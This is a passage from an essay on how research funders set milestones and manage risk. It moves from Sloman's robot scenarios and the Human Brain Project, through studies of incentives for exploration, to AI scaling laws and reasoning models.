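| There are only rungs, rails and a mallet | Build a ladder, then use it |
| The rungs are loose | Refuse to climb, explain why and suggest nails or glue |

The questions belong to what Sloman called meta-scenarios, in which the robot shows that it understands what it is doing. He also wanted "negative scenarios", which state what a project will not attempt, so that nobody reads too much into a success. If ARPA had stated in 1971 which kinds of sentence a successful system in its speech programme did not have to understand, its managers and researchers would have had less to argue about when Harpy passed.

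Sloman arranged the scenarios in a partial order, in which some come before others but many pairs have no ranking. Moving the ladder and explaining the climb are both harder than simply climbing, but neither includes the other. Suppose one robot manages the first three tasks in the table, and another manages only the first but can also say why it is climbing. With one point per task, the first robot wins by three to two if the explanation also earns one point, but loses by six to three if it earns five. Sloman accepted that any single score would mislead people in this way. For funders who insisted on one, he sketched a timetable of 10 points after one year, 40 after three, 60 after five and 200 after ten.

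Sloman used the same method in *The Architecture of Brain and Mind*, a proposal for British computer scientists and one of a series of "grand challenges" for the field. He compared the task to curing cancer, which has no definite end-point, rather than to reaching the Moon. He still wanted milestones, because otherwise many researchers would claim to be contributing and "simply continue what they were going to do anyway". He proposed starting from the distant goal and simplifying it into targets for twenty, ten, five, three and one years ahead. Researchers who disagreed about the intermediate steps could follow different routes. A possible target for 2019 to 2024 was a robot that could find its way round a home, boil a kettle, carry a tray of tea upstairs and discuss what it was doing. No robot could reliably do all of this by 2024.

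### Does this answer the objection to milestones?

Sloman's method removes part of the objection, because a long list of scenarios gives reviewers many partial results to look for in the years before a breakthrough. It also makes hacks harder, since a team can program a robot to fetch one box from one shelf but not to handle hundreds of varied, unfamiliar tasks and questions.

Even with this method, nobody can schedule discoveries. A scenario describes a result but not how to achieve it, and once Sloman assigned years to points, he was guessing dates like everybody else. His scenarios are therefore still milestones, though much better ones.

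The order of difficulty is also a guess. CoSy's partners expected to build the Philosopher on top of robots that could already move about and handle objects, and Sloman believed that no robot then in existence could handle the meta-scenarios. Today's language models can answer most of the ladder questions, including one about friction that he thought too hard for a child, although they have no experience of climbing. The physical tasks have turned out to be harder to automate than the explanations. A reviewer who followed the expected order in 2015 would have looked first for robots that climbed well and might have missed the most important line of research.

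Sloman and colleagues contrasted their approach with "forward chaining", in which researchers ask how to improve their existing methods, often on a fixed test. They complained that tests of recognising faces, animals and vehicles had little to do with acting in the world. But six years later neural networks proved themselves in a contest of this kind, ImageNet, and researchers then used those networks in robots too. ImageNet did lead towards the long-term goal, although Sloman and colleagues were right that such tests were not guaranteed to do so.

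The team found that most people struggled to describe distant scenarios in enough detail, so they devised a three-dimensional grid to help. One axis lists kinds of things, such as inert objects or intelligent agents. Another lists what a robot might do with them, such as perceive them, move them or talk about them. The third represents difficulty. Researchers could combine cells to produce new scenarios, and progress would mean filling more of the grid.

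### Another ten years of learning

Sloman thought training held the field back more than robot design did. *What We Cut from Education*, by his former doctoral student luccogzest, quotes an interview in which Sloman said that the ablest researchers should spend at least another decade after their first degree broadening their knowledge. For work on the mind, this would include mathematics, biology, psychology, philosophy and computing. They would have to show their progress to colleagues and mentors, but would not have to win grants or collect citations. He believed the existing pressures produced competent specialists and shallow papers, and that his alternative would produce people able to make deep advances.

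His main example was his own career. He started university in 1953, moved from mathematics to philosophy, first encountered AI in 1969 and did his first substantial AI project between 1975 and 1978, with Geoffrey Hinton among his collaborators. Nobody pressed him for grants or publications during those years.

We cannot tell from one successful career how often such freedom leads to good research, and some of the best-known advances in AI came from people with far less training. James Baker, Pomerleau and Krizhevsky were graduate students when they built Dragon, ALVINN and AlexNet, respectively. But all three worked in laboratories whose senior members had many years in the field and could protect an unusual idea. This suggests that a laboratory needs some people with the breadth Sloman described, though perhaps not that every researcher needs it. Even if he was entirely right, his remedy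 would have taken more than a decade to produce results.

### How a simulated brain won the money

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, expected much faster progress. In a 2009 talk he proposed simulating the brain's 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections on a supercomputer. "We can do it within 10 years," he said. According to Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*, he suggested that the simulation might even be conscious, and that it would lead to new drugs, faster computers and more intelligent robots. In 2005 he had started a project to simulate a small column of a rat's brain, but critics said that simulation could do little that was useful.

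The Commission was then planning two "flagship" projects of about €1 billion each, partly because it feared that European industry was falling behind. A jury of 25 experts, including at least one neuroscientist, chose the winners from six finalists. The Commission kept the jurors' names secret even afterwards. In January 2013 it announced that it would fund Markram's Human Brain Project and a project on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick.

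Christoph Ebell, who later became the Human Brain Project's executive director, described how people in such a competition come to exaggerate. In his account, someone in a meeting asks for a more exciting version, the applicants promise more, and soon everyone repeats the promise, "even the scientists". The formal proposal was more careful than Markram's talks. In *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024) quote the proposal's goal as shared computing facilities for brain research that would help "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". The goal they quote sets no date for that last step.

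Many neuroscientists doubted the science as well as the schedule. They argued that an exact copy of the brain's circuits would explain memory or emotion no better than an atom-by-atom copy of a computer would explain its software. Others thought Markram's approach was premature. The project's reputation depended on him being right about both objections.

### The revolt of 2014

The project started work in October 2013 and was in trouble within months. Markram and the two other members of its executive committee cut much of the research on cognition, and a network of 18 laboratories left. In July 2014 more than 150 scientists sent the Commission an open letter, which soon had over 800 signatures. Science|Business' *Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project* reports that the signatories questioned the project's scientific validity and management, and threatened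 a boycott. They thought the cuts had turned a collaboration between disciplines into a computer science project.

The project's directors set up a mediation committee of 27 scientists from inside and outside the project, and all but two of them largely agreed with the critics. The committee's report, published in March 2015, describes extensive conflicts of interest. Markram and two colleagues controlled the board that divided the money among 112 institutions, and some of that money went to their own work. Markram also sat on all the boards that were supposed to advise him. The mediators said the project had raised "unrealistic expectations" and lost scientific credibility as a result. They wanted it to restore the research on cognition, open part of its budget to outsiders, pursue fewer activities and set goals it could achieve in the time available. Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul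 Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015) adds that the directors were to break the simulation into smaller tasks.

The Commission's reviewers had reported a few days earlier. In a presentation to its funders that September, the Human Brain Project (2015) described their verdict as positive and said they had found it had fulfilled many of its expected goals. The reviewers also required changes to the management, but they were much less explicit than the mediators about what was wrong. Both verdicts could be accurate, because the reviewers were comparing the project with its plan and the mediators were asking whether the plan made sense. The project could therefore meet its milestones for a year while hundreds of experts in its own field thought it was on the wrong path.

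The directors accepted the criticisms. They replaced the three-person committee with a larger board, restored the research on cognition and made every group, including Markram's, reapply for funding every two years. Markram lost his place in the leadership. The main aim gradually changed from simulating a brain to providing shared data, software and computing services, later called EBRAINS.

### What ten years produced

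The project received €607 million instead of the promised €1 billion. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, €406 million came from the EU and the rest from partners, although Pipa and colleagues count the whole sum as EU money. The original plan relied on member states and other national sources for about $570 million. Few had committed by 2015, and Research Professional News reported that EU funding was also shrinking while the scientific goals were widening.

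Human Brain Project researchers never simulated a whole human brain. While the project was still running, The Conversation's *The Human Brain Project* reported that the best software on the fastest supercomputers could simulate only 1% of one. One of the project's most detailed models covered about 5 million neurons in a region important for memory, or roughly one for every 17,000 in the brain. Nobody had a complete wiring diagram of a human brain to copy. In 2024, a year after the project ended, researchers published a complete diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons.

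The Human Brain Project did produce a three-dimensional atlas of about 200 brain regions, which researchers around the world can use, and two computers modelled loosely on networks of neurons. Its researchers also developed personalised brain models to help surgeons locate the source of epileptic seizures, and began testing them in a trial with 356 patients. *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, the project's own final account, lists 3,137 publications and 92 patent applications.

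Pipa and colleagues, five experts whom the Commission appointed to evaluate the project, were enthusiastic about much of this, especially EBRAINS. They had taken part in the project's regular reviews, so they were partly judging work they had helped to monitor. Even so, they called its research on brain-inspired AI "quite fragmented" and found that it had little direct effect on the applications the proposal had foreseen. They saw no successful overall strategy for the robotics work. They also report that the project exceeded nine of its fifteen performance targets, particularly those for the number of institutions using or contributing to EBRAINS. The project could meet such targets without getting any closer to a simulated brain.

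Other scientists were less impressed. Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist in the project, said, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Fred Wolf, who left the project after signing the open letter, had expected ten years of work to produce a conceptual breakthrough.

### Many groups or one promised object

The Commission's two approaches had different weaknesses. In the cognitive systems programme, separate consortia tried separate ideas, so one failed project did not discredit the rest. But a project's four years of funding allowed it to combine only a few abilities in a robot. The Human Brain Project had ten years, about 500 researchers and a common goal, but these did not overcome the fragmentation that CoSy's partners had complained about. Its six technical platforms began as rather independent efforts, and in 2023 one board member said that the robotics work still had "zero link"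 to the clinical group.

The single goal also made mistakes more damaging. Like Japan's Fifth Generation project, the Human Brain Project tied many institutions to one approach, and it took a public revolt to change that. In the United States, critics raised similar doubts about the government's BRAIN Initiative in 2013. The National Institute of Mental Health paused it and asked 15 experts to spend a year redefining it in public workshops. The resulting programme offered competing grants for new tools to measure and stimulate the brain, with no single product to deliver. It had a grand name to appeal to Congress, but if one team's method failed, others could continue.

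The graphene flagship had the same funder and promised budget as the Human Brain Project but avoided such a revolt, which shows that size alone was not the problem. Its leaders loosely coordinated an open network, and their task was to find commercial uses for a material that already existed, whereas Markram's plan required knowledge about the brain that nobody had.

More money or a better manager would not have produced a simulated human brain by 2023, because both the computers and the data were missing. But researchers could plan much of the work on the atlas and the software in advance. If the project had made these its main aim from 2013, it might have avoided two years of conflict and begun joining its platforms together sooner. The EU's share of €406 million could instead have given about 500 researchers the decade of learning that Sloman wanted, at an assumed €80,000 a year each.

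Either alternative would have been harder to get funded. Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist who was not involved, doubted that the project would have been funded without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". CoSy's partners had received a grant despite admitting that their goal was out of reach, but they had asked for much less than the Human Brain Project's billion euros.

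## Studies that compare ways of funding research

The Commission could spend the Human Brain Project's money only once, so nobody knows what 500 independent researchers would have done with it. We cannot learn from the history of any single programme what would have happened if the funder had arranged the money differently. DARPA's two driverless vehicles came closer to providing a comparison, but the university team had other advantages besides looser deadlines.

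The programmes that people write about may also be unusual. In *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*, Cheney and Van Atta examined how nine DARPA programmes began, relying in most cases on one interview and some background material. They warn that DARPA publicises its successes more than its failures, and that their findings may not hold for the rest of the agency because they did not pick the nine at random. Several interviewees thought their own programme was atypical.

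Programme documents are not always reliable evidence. Roland and Shiman asked DARPA staff to name one document from Strategic Computing that they could accept at face value, and the staff could not think of any. The essayist Gwern, in *ARPA and SCI*, a review of their book, argues that the programme's failures had little to do with who managed it, because the vehicles and expert systems needed methods or computing power that did not exist. Gwern also mentions a success, a logistics planner called DART, which reportedly saved the Defense Department more money in the first Gulf War than the whole programme had cost. Strategic Computing may therefore have paid for itself even though it failed to produce machine intelligence.

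Comparing two groups of researchers in the same years removes at least one of these problems, since both have the same technology available.

### A known method and a new one

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a researcher's choice between exploitation (improving or repeating an approach that already works) and exploration (trying one whose value is unknown). The researcher succeeds or fails in each of two periods. The figures below are invented but fit the model's conditions.

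The known method succeeds half the time. The new one has a 40% chance of success in the first period. If it succeeds, the researcher keeps it, and its chance in the second period is 90%, because the first success was evidence that the method is good. If it fails, the researcher goes back to the known method. The expected number of successes is:

- **Known method throughout:** 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0
- **New method first:** 0.4 + (0.4 × 0.9) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 1.06

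Exploring is better overall, even though the new method has a 40% chance of success in the first period, compared with 50% for the known method. The gain grows with the time available to use a discovery. Over ten periods, the known method yields 5 successes on average, while trying the new one once and then keeping the better method yields about 6.3.

Whether the researcher explores depends on when the funder pays:

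| Payment for a success | Expected pay, known method | Expected pay, new method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in either period | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| 2 in the first period, 1 in the second | 1.50 | 1.46 |
| 0 in the first period, 1 in the second | 0.50 | 0.66 |

Paying equally for early and late success favours the new method only slightly, and the advantage would disappear if that method took a little more effort. Paying more for early success makes the known method more attractive, while paying only for late success clearly favours the new one.

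A researcher who earns nothing for early success might do nothing in the first period. Manso therefore makes the later reward large enough to discourage idling. Under his best contract for exploration, a researcher who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. For very risky methods, the funder may even pay for an early failure, since failure suggests that the researcher tried something new. In *Incentives for Innovation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2008), Manso gave academic tenure as an example of protection against failure.

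The funder also has to commit credibly in advance. If it can offer contracts for only one period at a time, encouraging exploration costs more, and if the new method takes enough extra effort, no series of short contracts will persuade anyone to try it. This is a problem for agencies that depend on annual budgets. For example, ten months before Harpy's first demonstration, ARPA's speech researchers heard that their funding was in doubt.

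In Manso's model, the threat of dismissal discourages both idling and exploring, and either effect can be larger, so he does not conclude that funders should never dismiss anyone. Manso also assumes that the researcher has a reliable method to fall back on, which someone trying to give a computer common sense in 1975 did not have.

### Selling lemonade

*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested these ideas at Harvard Business School's computer laboratory. Each participant ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing the stand's location and the lemonade's price, colour, and sugar and lemon content. A letter from the previous manager recommended selling expensive, sour, green lemonade in the business district, and mentioned that he had never tried selling anywhere else. The most profitable choice was cheap, sweet, pink lemonade near the school.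 Participants who moved there had to change at least two other things before they earned as much as the manager had, so exploring usually lost them money at first.

The researchers assigned 293 people at random to five pay schemes. They paid in "francs", worth one US cent each:

| Pay | Choices of a new location, rounds 1–10 | Finished at the school | Average best round (francs) |
|---|---|---|---|
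| Fixed 50 francs a round | 60% | 60% | 128 |
| Half of all profits | 51% | 40% | 117 |
| Half of the profits from rounds 11–20 only | 82% | 80% | 145 |
| As above, but dismissed after round 10 if profits are below 800 francs | 47% | 45% | 126 |
| As above, with 250 francs for anyone dismissed | 59% | 65% | 134 |

For the two groups who could be dismissed, the last two columns leave out those who were.

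People whose pay depended only on profits from the last ten rounds did best. They also made higher average profits over all 20 rounds than the groups on a fixed wage or a share of all profits, although their own average pay was lower. Those on a share of all profits mostly adjusted the old manager's recipe. The fixed-wage group could explore without losing pay, but explored less carefully. Only 55% of them kept good records of what they had tried, compared with 82% of those paid only for later profits. On this evidence, a funder should let researchers fail early but still reward them for what they eventually produce.

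The fourth scheme most resembles a grant with a strict midterm milestone. Participants could reach 800 francs without leaving the business district, and the threat of dismissal nearly halved the proportion who finished at the school. Paying dismissed participants partly reversed this drop.

The experiment is good evidence about how people respond to pay, because participants were assigned to pay schemes at random. It is less informative about how much exploration a research funder should want. There was always a better location among only three, and a participant could find it within an hour, whereas researchers looking for a route to machine intelligence could not be sure that one existed or that they would find it soon.

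### Two ways of paying biologists

In 1980 the biologist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. Reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi spent most of the grant on it anyway. The method worked, and when he applied for renewal in 1984 the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel prize for this work in 2007.

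Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, tell this story but wanted to know whether it was typical. They compared ordinary NIH grants with appointments from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a wealthy non-profit that says it funds "people, not projects":

| | HHMI appointment | Ordinary NIH grant |
|---|---|---|
| What the funder chooses | A scientist, whom a university has nominated | A described project |
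| Length | Usually five years, and typically renewed at least once | Three to five years |
| Changes of direction | Encouraged | Limited until the next application |
| Evidence for renewal | Five best papers and a short plan | A long list of accomplishments |
| If the funder says no | Two more years of support while the scientist looks for other money | Support can end abruptly |

HHMI gives scientists time, but not indefinitely. It ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28% of the remaining ones at the second. Scientists' achievements significantly affected their chances of renewal only at the second review, much as in Manso's contract.

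HHMI picks scientists who are already doing very well, so simply comparing them with other scientists would be unfair. Azoulay and colleagues therefore took 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 and looked for similar people among 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, most of whom relied on NIH money. They estimated each person's chance of an HHMI appointment from facts such as career stage, type of laboratory, earlier grants and number of highly cited papers. They dropped anyone without a plausible counterpart in the other group, which left 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prize winners. They then gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled HHMI's choices, and compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

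In the study's preferred estimate, an HHMI appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, the number among the most-cited 5% by 55%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 97%. HHMI scientists also moved further from their earlier topics and worked on newer ones. HHMI scientists and the comparison group published at similar rates for about three years, and the rates diverged only after four or five, so a funder who compared the groups at the end of a three-year grant would have seen no benefit from the extra freedom.

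The HHMI scientists also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. Azoulay and colleagues take this as a sign that the scientists took more risks, because more flops are hard to explain if HHMI simply picks the most talented people. But the HHMI scientists published 39% more papers overall, so more flops would be expected anyway. The two percentages come from different statistical methods and are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the proportion of flops may hardly have changed.

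It is also unclear which part of the HHMI arrangement helped, because its scientists got longer terms, more freedom, better feedback and much more money together. They did not publish more papers per dollar than scientists with NIH grants. Talented students may also have preferred HHMI laboratories. The matching accounted for differences that the researchers could measure, but HHMI's judges may have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new.

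Even if the whole effect is real, a government could not double a country's breakthroughs by giving everyone HHMI's terms, because by definition only 1% of papers can be among the 1% most cited. Azoulay and colleagues say their results are not a criticism of the NIH, since HHMI funds only exceptional scientists and nobody knows how well its approach would work on a larger scale.

### Managers who can change the plan

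A funder can also keep milestones but let an expert rewrite them. In a passage that Gwern quotes, Pierre Azoulay and co-authors wrote in 2018 that agencies on the ARPA model give their programme directors substantial authority to design programmes, choose projects and actively manage them. They thought the model suited research with a practical mission on "nascent S-curves", meaning technologies still improving slowly that may soon improve much faster.

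The best data come from ARPA-E, a US Department of Energy agency modeled on DARPA. In *Know when to fold ‘em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) used these data to study how a public funder manages risk after awarding a grant, when most public agencies intervene very little. The paper reports that ARPA-E's staff can abandon a project, or reduce or extend its budget or timetable. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone* reports that a manager can quickly end a project that is making no progress. A committee of the National Academies counted this active management among the agency's three defining features.

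Manso's figures show why the power to change a plan is valuable. If a contract obliged the researcher to use the new method in both periods, the expected number of successes would be 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, compared with 1.0 for the known method. Being able to switch after a failure raises the new method's figure to 1.06. The new method is therefore worth trying only if somebody can change the plan, and a milestone is useful because it marks when to consider a change. Japan's Fifth Generation project had regular stages but no prompt to switch.

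This is a better argument for milestones than the usual one about accountability. A missed milestone leads to a decision about what to do next, which may be to extend the project. The researcher does not have to predict the discovery. IPTO's directors worked in a similar way in the 1960s, with less paperwork.

Expert managers may also choose bolder projects than committees do. In a separate study of ARPA-E's internal records, Goldstein and Kearney found that its programme directors tended to fund proposals that reviewers disagreed about, and seemed to prefer those that reviewers called "creative". The projects they chose did not perform significantly worse in the short term. That is encouraging, though we can infer little from it about whether they led to more breakthroughs.

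The evidence for active management is weaker than the evidence about HHMI or the lemonade stands, because ARPA-E did not run similar projects with and without it. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure*, in Issues in Science and Technology, is by the first, temporary head of ARPA-H, a health agency that the US government created in 2022. The former official worries about creating a "cargo cult" that copies the outward features of an ARPA without what makes it work, and calls for people to start testing predictions about why the model succeeds.

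Officials who are free to fund risky research may make little use of that freedom. From 1990 to 2006, a National Science Foundation programme let its directors approve small, risky grants without outside reviewers. Franzoni and Veugelers (2025), in *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda*, report that evaluators judged the programme highly successful at producing transformative science, yet the directors routinely spent only a small part of the available money.

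### Do reviewers penalise risk?

Franzoni and Veugelers's review, updated in January 2026, also gathers recent evidence on how funders treat unusual work. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) examined renewals of ordinary NIH grants and found that scientists whose first grant had led to riskier work were 4% to 9.5% less likely to have it renewed. Capecchi's enthusiastic renewal may therefore have been unusual.

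The European Research Council (ERC), which the EU set up to fund "high gain/high risk" research, seems to have a similar problem. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2025) found that applicants who had published highly novel papers were less likely to win its grants. The penalty was larger for younger applicants, unless they worked at leading institutions. Early-career researchers who won did more novel work afterwards than those who lost, but this was partly because the losers became more cautious, perhaps to improve their chances next time. Part of the difference is therefore harm done by rejection rather than a benefit of the grants.

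At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private Danish funder, panel discussions seem to put novel proposals at a small disadvantage. Feliciani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) found that individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores. After the panel's discussion, however, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to be funded than conventional ones with the same scores. The average success rate was 21.4%.

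Some funders, including the Swiss National Science Foundation and the British Academy, now use partial lotteries. A panel rejects the weak proposals and then draws lots among those that pass, or only among those that tie. Another option is to give each panel member a "golden ticket" to fund one proposal that the others dislike. If panels become cautious mainly when they have to agree, both methods should help. Simulations by Feliciani and colleagues suggest that golden tickets may help, and that lotteries may help in some cases. Franzoni and Veugelers say that funders are still testing the effects, so nobody can yet claim that lotteries produce more breakthroughs.

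There is even less evidence on grant length. Franzoni and Veugelers cite no study that changed only the length of a grant, and they list long-term grants to individuals among the measures that still need systematic evaluation. Tenure offers an indirect test because it gives researchers security without necessarily giving them more money. Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), among others, found that academics produce more novel work and depart further from their earlier research after getting tenure. But tenure also comes at a particular age and to people who have already succeeded, so security may not be the only cause of these changes.

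There is also some evidence on the other side. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) found a "pivot penalty", meaning that researchers' new papers have less impact the further they move from their previous work. The penalty seems to have grown over time. A funder who encourages people to change direction should expect many of them to do worse, at least by the usual measures. As Franzoni and Veugelers point out, many novel or risky proposals have no real potential for a breakthrough, so it remains to be shown that funding more of them would produce more breakthroughs.

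### From biology and energy to AI

People explore less when they would lose money or a job for failing early, and this is the finding most likely to hold for AI. It does not depend on the details of biology or selling lemonade, and it fits the caution of Martin Marietta's engineers.

ARPA-E's style of management should suit some AI research particularly well. Franzoni and Veugelers think that funding in stages works best for projects that can start small and run quick tests. They consider such projects uncommon in the natural sciences because much of the work needs expensive equipment, but many AI researchers can test an idea in days on an ordinary computer. A manager also needs to recognise progress, which in energy research often means a cheaper or more efficient device. Progress in speech recognition can be measured by error rates, but reviewers of CoSy's robots had no comparable number.

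HHMI's effect would probably not be the same size in AI research. Its biologists already had laboratories where they could carry out their ideas, whereas AI researchers often had to wait for faster computers.

Five-year terms might also have been too short. Twenty-six years passed between the 1986 paper that popularised backpropagation and AlexNet's victory in 2012. A neural network researcher given an HHMI-style appointment in 1986 would have faced five reviews in that time. If the first review had ended 15.5% of appointments, and each later one 28%, as HHMI's second review did, about 22% of these researchers would still have had their funding when AlexNet won.

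## AI companies, 2017–2026: predictable scaling and unpredictable inventions

None of the funders in the earlier cases could say how much doubling a machine's budget would improve it. From 2020, companies that build language models could make a fair estimate, because researchers had found that a model's prediction error falls by a regular amount each time its builders multiply the computing power by a given factor. Companies then spent far more on AI than any of the governments described above. That money and a few unscheduled inventions ended the slow period.

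### What a scaling law predicts

A language model is a neural network that takes a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. To measure its error, researchers test it on text it has not seen and note the probability *p* it gave to each token that came next. The loss is the average of −ln *p*. A token contributes a loss of 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 2.30 if the probability was one tenth. Perplexity expresses the loss as a number of equally likely choices, so a loss of 2.30 corresponds to a perplexity of 10, the same as guessing at random among ten tokens.

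In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, a physicist working with OpenAI, and his colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. A scaling law is a measured regularity linking a model's error to the computing power, data and size that went into its training. For computing power *C*, they found roughly:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss and C₀ is a constant that researchers fit to their experiments. Ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A hundred times the computing power cuts it by about 21%. To halve the loss, a company would need about a million times as much computing power (2²⁰). These improvements are small, but they were remarkably regular over many orders of magnitude of computing power.

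Kaplan and colleagues had advised companies to put most of any extra computing power into larger networks and relatively little into more text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the law, finding that network size and the amount of text should grow equally. A company with ten times the computing power should therefore make both about 3.2 times as large. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion, after training with about the same computing power. Later researchers traced Kaplan and colleagues' mistake partly to the small size of the models in their 2020 experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues also included a minimum loss in the law, because text is partly unpredictable. More computing power reduces only the part of the loss above that minimum.

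### Money on a schedule

A company can predict a large model's loss by training a series of small models and fitting a curve to their losses. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes predicting the model's final loss from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Such predictions are why teams are willing to "bet a year of cluster time" on a curve, according to the online chapter *Scaling Laws*. Companies can schedule a training run because they know how many chips they need, how long the chips will run and roughly what loss to expect. The engineers of the first stealth aircraft similarly knew their central principle before they began.

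Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, six months before Kaplan and colleagues published the curve. But the curve gave executives a reason to expect that the next, larger model would be better, and they acted on it. The computing power used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta told investors to expect combined capital spending of about $500 billion that year, much of it on data centres for AI. At that rate, ignoring inflation, about every eighteen hours they would spend as much as the whole Strategic Computing programme cost.

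Investors wanted a lower loss only if it led to products, and they had to guess whether it would until ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, attracted millions of paying customers. After that, investors could track revenue as well as loss, whereas ARPA's speech researchers never had a customer they could cite.

### What the curve leaves out

The scaling law predicts how well a model guesses words, but not what the model will be able to do. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the losses of the company's models on one set of text. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76, only 23% below GPT-3.5, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Nobody looking at the numbers in 2022 could have worked out that research mathematics would become possible at a loss of 0.76 rather than 0.85 or 0.5. Eliezer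 Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, remarked that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear where.

Some abilities get worse before they get better. One test describes a gambler who lost a good bet or won a bad one, and asks whether the bet was sensible given the odds. Larger models had done worse on it than smaller ones because they were swayed by the outcome. GPT-4 reversed the trend and got nearly all the questions right. An investor following that test would have seen scores fall before they rose, a pattern that worries reviewers, while the models' loss fell smoothly throughout.

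The curve also describes a given method, which somebody has to invent. The most important invention was the transformer, which eight researchers at Google published in 2017 while trying to improve machine translation. Earlier networks for language, such as Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's long short-term memory (LSTM), read one word at a time and carried a running summary forward. A detail from the first sentence had to survive hundreds of updates to that summary, and the computer could not start on word 200 until it had finished word 199.

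A transformer compares all the words in a passage with one another directly:

1. For each word, the network calculates a score for how relevant every other word is to it.
2. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
3. It mixes in information from the other words in proportion to those weights.

In "the cup slid off the tray because it was wet", the network can give "tray" a high weight when working out what "it" refers to. During training, the network can compare words this way for every word at once, which suits graphics processors well. Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal had added a similar comparison, called attention, to step-by-step translation networks in 2014. The Google team's new idea was to drop the step-by-step processing.

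Training models to reason followed seven years later. Until then, companies had relied mainly on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a vast amount of text. OpenAI added a great deal of reinforcement learning to train o1, which it released in September 2024. In this method, the model tries to solve a mathematics or programming problem and writes out its steps. A program checks the final answer, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely.

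This second stage hardly touches the loss from pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), give scores for four OpenAI models on a combined measure of ability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Starting point for comparison | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
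| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

o3 was more capable than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's own index of AI abilities rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. This acceleration roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models.

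Meanwhile, pretraining itself seemed to stall. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that OpenAI's losses barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. GPT-4.5 was an exception, but Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* notes that OpenAI quietly retired it. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's builders, said that "pretraining as we know it will unquestionably end". Then, from GPT-5.3 onwards, OpenAI's losses began falling steeply again. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, worries that the shape of the loss curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI concedes that it had little unseen text to test on.

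If the graph is right, a funder who judged OpenAI by loss alone in late 2024 would have seen almost no progress since GPT-4 and might have withdrawn just as the reasoning models appeared. OpenAI could move its researchers and computers to the new method without having to get a contract amended. In Manso's model, this freedom to change plans makes exploration worthwhile, and OpenAI had it on a larger scale than any public laboratory could.

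### Steady gains or a few inventions?

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that better methods arrived in something close to a steady stream, rather than in rare large jumps. It estimated that these methods cut the computing power needed for a given performance by a factor of about 20,000 in nine years. The transformer accounted for a factor of seven. Because such gains multiply, researchers compare their logarithms, and ln 7 is about 20% of ln 20,000. On this estimate, the transformer contributed as much as nearly two years of ordinary progress, and the rate of progress did not clearly slow after its release.

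Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce these gains by experiment. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more computing power it needed to reach the same loss. Most replacements increased the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so multiplying the separate gains over an LSTM predicts a factor of 21.7, but the researchers measured 7.9 when they made all the changes together.

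They then compared whole networks at different sizes, and found that the transformer's lead over the LSTM grew with the computing power. At a modest level of performance the LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the transformer, and at a better level 29 times as much. By extrapolation, the gap was about 77-fold for the largest training runs of 2017. For 2023 the researchers could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM:

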